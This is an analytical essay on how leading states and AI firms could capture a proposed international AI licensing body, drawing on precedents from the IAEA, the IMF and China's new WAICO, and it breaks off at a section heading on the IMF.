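# How leading states and firms could capture an international AI licensing body, and how to guard against it

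## What the licensing body would do and what capture means

An international AI licensing body is a proposed organisation that would grant, refuse or withdraw permission to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some proposals have it license developers directly, while others have it certify the national regulators that do. The main worry is capture, meaning that its decisions repeatedly serve the states that lead in AI or the firms that need its licences, because those states and firms have worked to influence them. No such body exists, so evidence about its weak points has to come from older organisations, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Seabed Authority, and from the bodies that write technical standards.

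### Two ways to license frontier AI

When an activity requires a licence, nobody may start it until a regulator agrees, whereas normally anyone may start until a government objects. For frontier AI, the activity is mainly training, the very long computation that produces a model, and then the model's release. An examiner has to decide before the model exists, or at least before the public can use it, and so has to rely on a forecast of the danger, with no accident to study.

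Under direct licensing, a developer applies to the international body, describing its planned model, the hardware and the safety tests. The body's staff then recommend a decision to a board of member states. The body therefore holds commercial and military secrets, so a leading state (one that hosts frontier developers or controls the hardware they need) has good reason to refuse the arrangement. Under certification, the developer applies to its own government's regulator, and the international body examines the regulator.

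Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the certification design in some detail. Their International AI Organization would audit countries much as the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping do, checking both the laws on the books and the capacity to enforce them. To pass, a country could have to run three kinds of licence:

- a licence for each frontier model, required once training uses more than a set amount of computation. The firm reports the training method, data and hardware in advance, and the firm or a third party evaluates the risks;
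- a licence for the firm, which depends on its security and its record of obeying the rules;
- a licence for large data centres, with 1,000 specialised chips as the example. Operators may not supply computing power to unlicensed firms or projects, and must report customers who train frontier models.

The example threshold for the model licence is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. Assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable value for the best chips of 2023, a thousand chips would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 starts at 10^26, a hundred times the 2023 example. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to keep adjusting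 the number as algorithms improve, and whoever adjusts it also decides which firms need a licence.

The proposed organisation would have no power to punish anyone. Instead, certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries and, if they chose, withhold chips. In a stronger version, a state must write these trade barriers into its own law before it can be certified, so that enforcement happens by default and sparing an offender takes political effort. The weak point, acknowledged in the proposal, is that a few key markets could leave and set off a cascade that reduces the regime to its weaker form or ends it. A leading state could therefore benefit from threatening to leave, even if it never does.

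The proposal describes industry capture of standards bodies as a constant danger and recommends a board that includes technical and civil-society representatives as well as representatives of frontier and non-frontier states. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would need at least the data-centre licence. The title page lists their affiliation, with a note that the text does not necessarily represent employers' views.

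The choice of design affects whom states and firms would pressure. Under direct licensing, they would target one set of examiners and one board. Under certification, a firm can win over its national regulator first, and the home state then defends that regulator before the international body. The penalties also differ in size. Refusing a licence stops a project, whereas refusing a certificate shuts a country's whole AI industry out of foreign markets, and it is hard to imagine a young organisation doing that to a leading state. Certification does have the advantage that no single captured office decides every case. The two designs can also be combined. For example, Trager and colleagues would let small states delegate the monitoring of their firms to the international staff.

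### Where the politics stand in December 2026

The governments pressing for an international institution have so far asked for less than licensing. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not ask for a power to refuse permission. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. Stubb also prefers an IAEA-like body but left the form open to avoid a quarrel over the UN, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό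 ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the start, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. By late November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this count deserves some caution.

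Firms as well as governments have signed a rival text, the Paris Call, which came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held on 9 November with governments and the heads of seven AI companies. In it, developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would use trade as leverage, as the 2023 proposal did, but without an organisation to carry out inspections.

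UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Barbados on 23 November, asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, as The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's closing call, as quoted by dpa-AFX, was only for states to "begin discussions". Gill had said beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wants national approaches that fit together instead of a single model, which is closer to certification than to direct licensing. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

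Since then the calls have continued without changing much. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relayed a Politico report. Washington is on another path. On 3 December officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an external auditor by the end of December, in a White House statement that the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). There the firms write their own standards and hire their own auditor. The UN General Assembly planned an informal plenary for 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the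 rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

### An example body

Any licensing body would oversee an industry concentrated in the United States and China. A co-chair told a United Nations meeting that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this concentration limits other countries' access to the technology and their ability to shape standards and governance.

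The example here is a hypothetical body with five member states and an annual budget of $200 million. Its members cast different numbers of votes, as IMF members do.

| Member | Share of votes | Licensees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | four, based in A and B |
| B | 30% | (see A) |
| C | 10% | none |
| D | 10% | none |
| E | 10% | none |

A licensee is a firm that holds or seeks a licence. C, D and E have no licensees, but a bad decision would still affect their citizens. In this example, the body's only purpose under the treaty is to prevent frontier AI from causing large-scale harm to the public.

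### How to tell capture from other failures

George Stigler started the modern theory of capture with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. A government can give subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes and fix prices. A few firms share the gains, so each has reason to spend money to get them. The costs are spread over so many people that none loses enough to fight back. His evidence included the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers relied heavily on trucks and where trucks posed less of a threat to railways. A body with four licensees that is meant to protect most of humanity comes close to the extreme case of this argument.

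Stigler's account, however, makes capture too easy to find. If any outcome that pleases the industry is enough to prove capture, no regulation can count as good for both the industry and the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture more strictly. Regulation is captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Someone who alleges capture must therefore set out an account of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted to move it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the regulation still benefits the public overall, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. A licensing body that certified dangerous systems as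 safe could be strongly captured, because its approval would allay suspicions that people might otherwise have acted on.

Both works have national regulators and their industries in view. An international body has states as members, and they have interests of their own. Capture of such a body is the repeated diversion of its decisions from its public purpose to the interests of some members or licensees, brought about by their own efforts. Four questions test an accusation:

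1. What is the body's public purpose, in words definite enough to hold a decision against?
2. Do several decisions depart from it in the same direction?
3. Do the departures benefit particular members or licensees?
4. Did those members or licensees work to bring the departures about, by means that someone can name?

Much that looks like capture fails one of these questions. If C backs B's candidate for director in return for a regional testing centre, they are bargaining openly over things the members are free to trade, and no examiner has changed a finding. A treaty privilege, such as the IAEA board seats reserved for the states most advanced in atomic technology, favours some members by a rule that everyone can read. Incompetence fails the fourth question because, although overworked examiners who miss a dangerous capability have helped the applicant, the applicant did nothing to cause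 the mistake. The answer changes if A kept the examiners overworked by blocking every new post. And when a licensee proposes a shorter form, and the staff adopt it after checking that it loses no safety information, the industry benefits without harming the public.

It is harder to say whether using a veto that every member accepted on joining counts as capture. Suppose the treaty lets state A block any withdrawal of a licence, and A blocks one against one of its own firms. The public may well be less safe, but A used a power that the other members knowingly gave it, and the remedy is to amend the treaty. Now suppose A tells the staff it will block the withdrawal of any firm's licence until they drop an inquiry into one of its own firms. The members never gave A control of inquiries, so if A does this regularly, it has captured the body.

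There is a serious objection to not counting the plain veto as capture. C, D and E may have signed because they would otherwise have lost access to A's chips, and consent on such terms is weak. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers diversion in the law itself as well as in its application, so they could call the veto clause capture, and Stigler would hardly have seen a difference. The narrower usage has a serious drawback, since it doesn't cover founders who write their advantage into the treaty. It is still useful because breaking a bargain calls for a different remedy than agreeing to a bad one, and a court or an auditor can deal only with the breach.

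The other difficult case is a lenient standard that outside experts also favour. The example body raises its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so many models no longer need a licence. All four licensees lobbied for the change and all four save money. Several university researchers had recommended the same figure because they judged that models below it pose little danger. The answer to questions three and four is yes, but we cannot answer yes to question two, because nobody has shown that the change departs from the body's purpose. The lobbying therefore does not count as capture.

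Much then depends on how independent the experts are of the licensees. Their income and what they said before the lobbying began both matter, but their evidence matters most. If the researchers saw only test results that the licensees chose to share, their agreement adds little to the licensees' own evidence. The answer to question two may also change over time if outside opinion turns against the threshold but the licensees keep it in place year after year. Strict licensing can be a warning sign as well as lenient licensing, because established firms can gain from rules that keep new competitors out.

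### States, firms and the routes they use

A leading state and its licensees should be treated as separate actors because their interests often conflict. A state that captures the body may want things no firm cares about, such as a look at a rival's unreleased models or a rule that keeps other countries a generation behind. Firms want quick decisions, cheap compliance and few competitors. Even a company and its own government can be at odds. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

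A state and its firms can act together when it suits them. Suppose a licensee in B fails a test of how well its model attacks computer networks. The firm complains to B's technology ministry. B's delegate then tells the board that B has concerns about the test's validity, proposes a review, and offers the help of an expert who is on leave from the licensee. D supports the review because B has hinted at easier access to chips. The minutes record only that one member state raised a technical concern and another agreed, so an investigator who wants to answer question four has to examine communications between the firm and the ministry. Under certification, the firm's influence is even harder to detect, because the state is the applicant and ordinarily speaks for its industry.

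Some critics think the firms are already the stronger partner. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch said of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal that politicians fail to see they are losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He added that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He would rather enforce existing European law and hacking statutes, with prison terms or fines in the billions. Delay also matters for the body's design, because a firm that prefers no regulator gains from every year of negotiation without having to capture anything.

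Influence over the example body can travel by four routes:

- **Votes and seats.** Only members have them. A and B hold 70 per cent of the votes together, and a seat on the board also gives its holder a say over the agenda and early sight of the papers.
- **Money.** A member can pay late, or pay extra for the work it likes. Licensees can pay too, if fees fund the body.
- **Seconded staff.** A secondment is the loan of an employee who keeps a post, and often a salary, with the lending government or firm. A new body will need such people badly, and they will go home to the lender afterwards.
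- **Industry expertise.** The licensees know most about their own systems. Where a firm may evaluate its own model, as Trager and colleagues would allow, the examiner starts from the applicant's account of the danger.

A threat to cut the budget works by influencing a vote, and a seconded engineer brings the employer's view of what a reasonable test looks like. A safeguard on one route can therefore shift influence to another. If the treaty capped A's votes but not its voluntary payments, A would have a strong incentive to pay for the examiners it preferred.

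## Choosing the founders, the host state and the board

Before any member can vote in a licensing body or withhold money from it, a few states have to write its treaty, choose its host state and fill its first board. Most of the eventual members are not yet there to object. The founders' choices also tend to last, because changing a rule usually takes more votes than the founders needed to adopt it. An advantage that founders write openly into the treaty can make later capture much easier, though it is not itself capture.

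### A new organisation in Shanghai

The newest case is China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists these 37 states in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was putting the number of founders at 38. None of them belongs to the G7 or the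 European Union.

WAICO's agreement covers only civilian AI. Its work is to train officials, match states that want AI with suppliers, and coordinate policy and technical standards. It does not license anything, and it is too young to have a record of decisions to test for capture. But its founding text shows how much a treaty can leave for its first members to decide.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has summarised the agreement article by article. The agreement sets up two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications.

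Magliveras was right to see a danger in these low numbers, but his arithmetic needs correcting. He wrote that with 29 members any 13 could carry a decision. The correct number is 14, because 20 members must attend (two-thirds of 29 is 19.33) and 14 of them must vote yes (two-thirds of 20 is 13.33). He also wrote that with three members, two would make a quorum and one could then decide alone. But if both vote, they must agree, because two-thirds of two rounds up to two. A single yes is enough only if the other member attends and abstains, and abstentions do not count as votes. Treaties often define "present and voting" to exclude abstentions. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, for example, defines it as casting a yes or a no. WAICO's Council would presumably settle the point in its rules of procedure.

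| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only the quorum attends and everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With 29 or 38 members, slightly less than half could bind the rest if attendance were poor. That risk is modest, and absent members can remove it by attending. The three-member case matters more because the first Council sets the scale of annual contributions, adopts the financial regulations, decides on applications from states that want to join, and elects the chairperson, whose powers the agreement leaves open. Two members could do all this over the objection of the third. Once there are 38 members and all of them vote, changing any of these decisions would take 26 votes, so 13 states could keep in place what two had adopted.

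In practice the founders have reasons not to set the rules alone. They must try for consensus first, and an organisation meant to speak for the developing world would lose credibility if two governments rushed its rules through. The other signatories can also protect themselves by ratifying quickly.

So far, few seem to have done so. The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China, as initiator and host, was the first state to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement around 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. *Россия стала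 соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, reports that the agreement itself takes effect on 26 November, the same day as the Russian resolution accepting it.

However, China and Russia account for only two ratifications, and the matching dates suggest that the site may have confused the two documents. WAICO's entry into force is therefore unconfirmed. China can settle the matter because it is also the treaty's depositary, the government that receives and counts the ratifications.

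The first Council will also control funding. Besides collecting annual dues, WAICO may accept contributions from governments, corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Anna Sytnik (Сытник), a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of countries, read the agreement for the newspaper Kommersant. She points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that it sets no limit on any one donor's share, requires no public register of donations and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. Sytnik does not oppose the project, which gives her criticisms some extra weight. A Council of three could accept a large corporate donor with two votes, before most of the signatories had a say in the safeguards.

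States that join later have to accept the existing rules. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relayed the South China Morning Post. The United States would need the Council's approval and would have one vote, the same as Dominica, under a chair and a scale of dues that others had chosen. A leading state that dislikes such terms can found its own group, and Pax Silica, the American alliance for AI and chip supply chains, is partly that. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Sytnik reports that the United States has a draft warning, not yet final, that states which also join the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one.

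#### Would a higher threshold help?

The obvious remedy is to require more ratifications before the treaty takes effect, which need not mean a long wait. The IAEA's Statute required 18, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, but it took effect in July 1957, nine months after the conference that approved it. Requiring every state on a list to ratify is much riskier. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because not all of the 44 states it lists have ratified it.

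Requiring about 20 states to ratify before an AI licensing body can start, including some without frontier developers, seems a sensible compromise. Under the WAICO rules, this would raise the smallest winning vote from two to ten, but slow ratification would delay the body's start.

Alternatively, the body could start early under rules that later expire. The rules of procedure, the scale of dues and the chair's appointment could all lapse when the twentieth member joins, unless the enlarged membership adopts them again. The founders would then need a two-thirds majority to keep them, and the newcomers could block it. Safety standards should not expire this way, because a gap in them would be dangerous.

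### What the host gains

A host state negotiates the headquarters agreement, issues the visas and usually supplies most of the clerical staff. These powers can become important in a dispute. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the United Nations in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Mahmoud Abbas and his delegation, so Abbas spoke by video.

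A licensing body would depend on its host more heavily than a debating chamber does. Suppose that state A hosts the example body but doesn't influence any of its votes. The test results of B's firms are stored on computers in A's territory, maintained by technicians who are subject to A's law. The treaty can bar A's police from the building, but B will still suspect that A's intelligence service reads the files, and B's firms will hand over as little as they can. An expert from C who wants to appeal against a decision in A's favour needs a visa from A.

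WAICO gives one state several of these advantages. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is the treaty's depositary. The agreement requires members to take the different regions into account when they choose the chair and the Secretariat, but Sytnik notes that it does not require rotation. It also does not provide for a permanent body of independent experts or binding arbitration. The lack of independent experts may be the largest gap, because a secretariat without its own experts has to borrow them from members, and China has far more AI specialists than nearly all the others.

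Observers disagree about what China wants from the position. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Bratislava institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that convening governments, training officials and setting standards gradually shape what everyone accepts as good practice. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it is a mistake to start from norm-setting. On the evidence so far, she sees the organization mostly as a container for projects that China already ran with individual countries, and she expects norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. She adds that the organization's members give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

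Either account could be true without the body having been captured. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 states, and wider access to AI is one of the purposes the members agreed to. To show capture, a critic would have to point to decisions that moved away from those purposes, such as a series of standards that shut out cheaper non-Chinese products and that the Secretariat had advised against in its own analysis.

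The safest host for a licensing body is a state with no frontier developers. The IAEA is based in Vienna, and Austria has never had a nuclear industry to protect. Austrian voters refused in 1978 to let the country's only nuclear power station open. Such a host has fewer local specialists to recruit, so the body would have to pay people to move. Examiners will have to travel to the data centres whichever city they live in.

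If a leading state insists on hosting the body, the treaty can at least bar its nationals from the chair. The World Bank and the IMF are both based in Washington. The World Bank's president, who also chairs its board, has always been an American citizen, while the head of the IMF has always been a European. So a host can give up the top job, although at the IMF it went to another group of founders. The rule does little by itself if the host's citizens hold the posts just below the chair and draft the papers.

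### How the IAEA fills its board

The IAEA offers the closest precedent for a technical body in which the most capable states have privileged seats. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, and Article VI of its Statute fills them as follows:

1. At least sixty days before the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials".
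2. The Statute divides the world into eight areas. If none of the ten comes from a given area, the board also designates the most advanced member there. In practice Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific have received seats in this way, which makes 13 designated seats.
3. The General Conference elects the other 22, nearly all of them under regional quotas.
4. Designated members serve for one year, and the board can designate them again without limit. Elected members serve for two, and most of them must then stand down for a term.

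The founders also helped choose the first board. An annex to the Statute put the 12 states that had negotiated the text on a preparatory commission of 18, which made the first designations to the board. The Statute originally reserved two board seats for uranium producers and named the four candidates, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. Members did not remove that clause until 1973.

When all 35 board members vote, a two-thirds majority takes 24 votes, two more than the 22 elected members have. The 13 designated members therefore have a blocking minority, so together they can stop a decision that needs two-thirds, but they can't pass one alone. The board requires two-thirds for only a few matters, above all the budget and the appointment of the Director General. It settles most questions by a simple majority, for which the elected members alone have enough votes. Even on the budget,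 blocking takes 12 no votes, so the designated members can't do it alone if two of them vote yes. Abstentions can lower the number of votes needed to pass a decision. In 2009 one member abstained, so Yukiya Amano won the post of Director General with 23 votes instead of the 24 he would otherwise have needed.

The board's designated members have split in recorded votes on Iran. In June 2022 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution criticising Iran's cooperation with inspectors, which passed by 30 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. All seven countries held designated seats. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China again voted no. Another resolution passed that November by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. The board meets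 in private, so these figures come from diplomats who spoke to the press.

So designated seats have protected the standing of individual states without the holders forming a bloc, at least over Iran. But Iran is a narrow sample because it divides the great powers. The technically advanced members might well agree about the cost of inspecting their own plants or the terms for exporting their technology. The board usually settles such matters by consensus, and outsiders then can't tell whose threat to vote no shaped the text.

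#### South Africa loses its seat

South Africa held the African designated seat from the beginning. It mined and exported uranium, and by the mid-1970s it was enriching some. In June 1977 a majority of the board designated Egypt instead, because of apartheid. Egypt had a small Soviet-designed research reactor and had clearly not overtaken South Africa in nuclear technology. South Africa returned to the board only after apartheid ended.

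The episode shows that a criterion can sound technical while leaving the decision to whoever holds a majority. South Africa was secretly preparing to build nuclear weapons, and an objective ranking would have kept it on the board that oversees inspections. That makes the episode an awkward example for critics of designated seats, even though they could cite it as proof that the test means little.

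#### Enlarging the board

Newcomers to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have found it easier to get a seat added than to take one from a sitting member. In 1984 the IAEA's General Conference agreed to make room for China by raising the number of seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology from nine to ten, and the change took effect in 1989. In 1999 it approved a larger reform that would expand the board to 43 seats. An amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of all members accept it, and this one was still not in force in 2025.

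The amendment's failure has hurt the elected members less than it might seem, because the amendment would give more states a seat but also give the advanced states a larger share of the board than they have now. It would create a board of 18 designated and 25 elected members. A two-thirds majority would take 29 of the 43 votes, leaving the elected members four short instead of the current two, and the designated group could still block a budget if three of its members defected. This is a reason to fix the ratio between kinds of seat in a licensing body's treaty from the start, since later members may be able to change only the total number of seats, or nothing at all.

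### Who counts as most advanced in AI?

The nuclear criterion had some basis in physical things: reactors, mines, enrichment plants. AI offers several measures, and each favours different states.

The easiest way to rank states for board seats is to count their notable models. On the 2025 count, the United States and China would clearly take the first two seats. But if a licensing body copied the IAEA and designated ten states, the other eight seats would depend on how the remaining 13 models were spread among all other countries. A single release could move an unranked state into third or fourth place. Someone also has to decide which models are notable.

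Computing power is harder to inflate, but it has to be counted either by where the chips are or by who owns them. A state that rents out land and electricity to American firms would rank as an AI power if chips were counted by location, but its seat would in effect pass to the United States if they were counted by ownership.

The IAEA's drafters included uranium producers by referring to source materials in its statute, and an AI treaty could include states in the AI supply chain in the same way. The Netherlands would then qualify because of its chip-making machines, and South Korea because of its memory chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors but is not a member of the United Nations, so a treaty among states might not give it a seat.

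Another objection to all three measures is that a seat for advancement rewards states for building the systems that the body is supposed to restrain, and gives governments one more reason to subsidise a national developer. A better criterion might be skill in testing AI for danger, shown by a working public institute whose results others can reproduce. That would favour states such as Britain, which has one, and reward work that the licensing body needs. But a state with powerful firms and no testing institute could be left without a designated seat, and might well refuse to join. A treaty could address this by giving leading states a seat by name and applying the testing criterion to the rest.

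Who applies the criterion matters at least as much as its wording. At the IAEA, the outgoing board judges which states are most advanced, so sitting members decide each year whether they still qualify. To avoid this, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two bodies that the General Assembly set up in 2025 to deliberate on AI, could in principle publish a ranking. But states would then lobby the panel and produce more of whatever it counted, and relying on the ranking alone would remove the discretion that the IAEA board used in 1977. A workable compromise is for outsiders to publish the ranking and for the board to depart from it only by a recorded vote, with written reasons. The 1977 board could have given honest reasons for its decision, but a board that dropped a qualified state for annoying A would find its decision harder to justify in writing.

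### A council that starts with two

Some designers would name the leading states instead of setting criteria for choosing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets out a draft agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development under a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement's Executive Council would begin with those two states, each with a veto.

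There is a good case for this. No agreement on frontier AI can work if either country stays outside, and neither will join without a veto, because neither will let a foreign majority shut down its leading firms. As rivals, each also has the motive and the expertise to catch the other bending the rules, whereas most governments on a board of 35 lack the staff to read a technical file. Two parties that distrust each other may also find it easier to agree on mutual inspections than on the wording of a general treaty, which is why the draft centres on verification.

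The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the council reaches no decision. Scher and colleagues propose a prohibition, which would mostly stay in place if the council deadlocked. In a licensing body, deadlock can instead leave a permission in place. Suppose A and B each have a veto in the example body. If licences run until the council withdraws them, A can keep a dangerous firm licensed indefinitely by vetoing withdrawal. If licences expire each year unless the council renews them, deadlock stops the firm, but B can then block renewals for A's firms to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs.

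Rivalry between A and B also protects the public only where their interests conflict. They might come to renew each other's licences with little scrutiny, and both might prefer to refuse a licence to a new developer in E. To outsiders, this would look like a successful partnership. C, D and E would have no vote against it and, unless the treaty gave them a right to see the files, no way to find out. The Security Council's history suggests that such an arrangement would be hard to soften later. UN members enlarged the Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965 but kept the five vetoes, because any amendment to the Charter needs the consent of the five states that hold them.

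If the two leading states will accept nothing else, the draft is still better than no agreement, because without one either could race ahead. In return for enforcing it, other states could ask that examiners decide whether a firm has broken the rules, and that the vetoes apply only to changes in the rules. They could also ask that the vetoes expire after a fixed period unless the full membership renews them, though it would be optimistic to expect both governments to sign that.

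### Seats and terms for everyone else

States without frontier developers bear the risks of AI and have no licensees to protect, so they are well placed to guard the body's purpose. Reserving seats for them is worthwhile only if there are enough reserved seats to block a motion. On a board of 15 that decides by two-thirds, a motion needs ten votes. Five reserved seats leave ten other members, who can pass a motion without any reserved member's support. With six reserved seats, the other nine would need at least one reserved member's vote. The number of reserved seats has to be decided before the voting rule, including whether to weight votes or require two majorities, because a voting rule cannot help a state that is not on the board.

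The group that has reserved seats should elect the members who fill them. If the whole membership chooses, A and B can pick the candidates who give them the least trouble. The treaty also needs to define the group, since a state with one small laboratory and a large foreign data centre could claim to be inside or outside it.

Fixed terms are less useful than they look if they bind only the weaker members. At the IAEA, most elected states leave the board after two years, just as their diplomats have learned the issues, while the United States has sat on every board since 1957. Rotation spreads the seats around, but it also strengthens the members who never leave. A treaty could apply the same limit to everyone, but a board that the United States or China had to leave for a year would lose much of its authority over their firms. A more realistic treaty would put firm limits on the terms of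 the chair and committee heads, whichever states hold those posts, and give reserved members longer terms of perhaps four years, with half of the seats falling vacant every two. Reserved members would also need a small technical staff of their own; otherwise they would be voting on papers that A's experts wrote.

Longer terms give a leading state more time to work on the people who hold the seats, and the pressure on Kazakhstan is a warning of this. If D depends on A for its chips, A can pressure D before a vote by hinting that it might cut off the supply, without taking away D's reserved seat. A secret ballot, like the one the IAEA board uses to choose a Director General, would make it harder for A to check how D voted. On licence decisions, however, it would also prevent D's citizens from learning whether their government had voted to approve a dangerous system.

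## Setting the voting rule

The licensing body's treaty must say how many votes each member casts and how many votes a decision needs. Equal votes, as in WAICO's Council, are the simplest choice, but the leading states are unlikely to let a majority of states without frontier developers decide whether their firms may operate. The usual compromise is weighted voting, as in the example body. The IMF, which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, has used it since the 1940s and now has 191 members.

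### How the IMF counts votes

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, currently about 1,450, plus one vote for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) of its quota, the sum it must pay into the IMF. The SDR is a unit whose value depends on five major currencies. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, by Petróczy (2026), an economist at Hungary's central bank, lists every member's votes. Basic votes make up nearly all of Nauru's 1,480 votes but less than half a per cent of Japan's 309,657.

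The IMF's founders gave each member 250 basic votes in 1944, which together made up about 11 per cent of all votes. The votes tied to members' quotas then grew while the number of basic votes per member stayed the same, so by the early 2000s basic votes made up only about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 fixed them at about 5.5 per cent of all votes. A licensing body that gives its members some equal votes should fix those votes as a percentage of the total from the start.

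Quotas also determine how much a member can borrow, so members argue about them for several reasons. Since 2008 they have used a formula as a non-binding guide. It gives 50 per cent of the weight to a country's share of world GDP, 30 per cent to openness (mainly trade), 15 per cent to how much its trade income and capital flows vary, and 5 per cent to its reserves. The IMF's board acknowledged when it adopted the formula that many members had reservations. Actual quota shares lag far behind the formula. China has 6.08 per cent of the votes, slightly less than Japan, whose economy is less than a quarter the size of China's.

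The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes in the IMF. Most decisions take a simple majority, but the most important ones, including any change in quotas, take 85 per cent. The United States can block these alone, because the other 190 members have only 83.51 per cent. A veto requires more than 15 per cent, and no other member comes close, so the others can block these decisions only as a group. Japan, China and Germany, for example, have 17.53 per cent together.

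### Waiting for Congress

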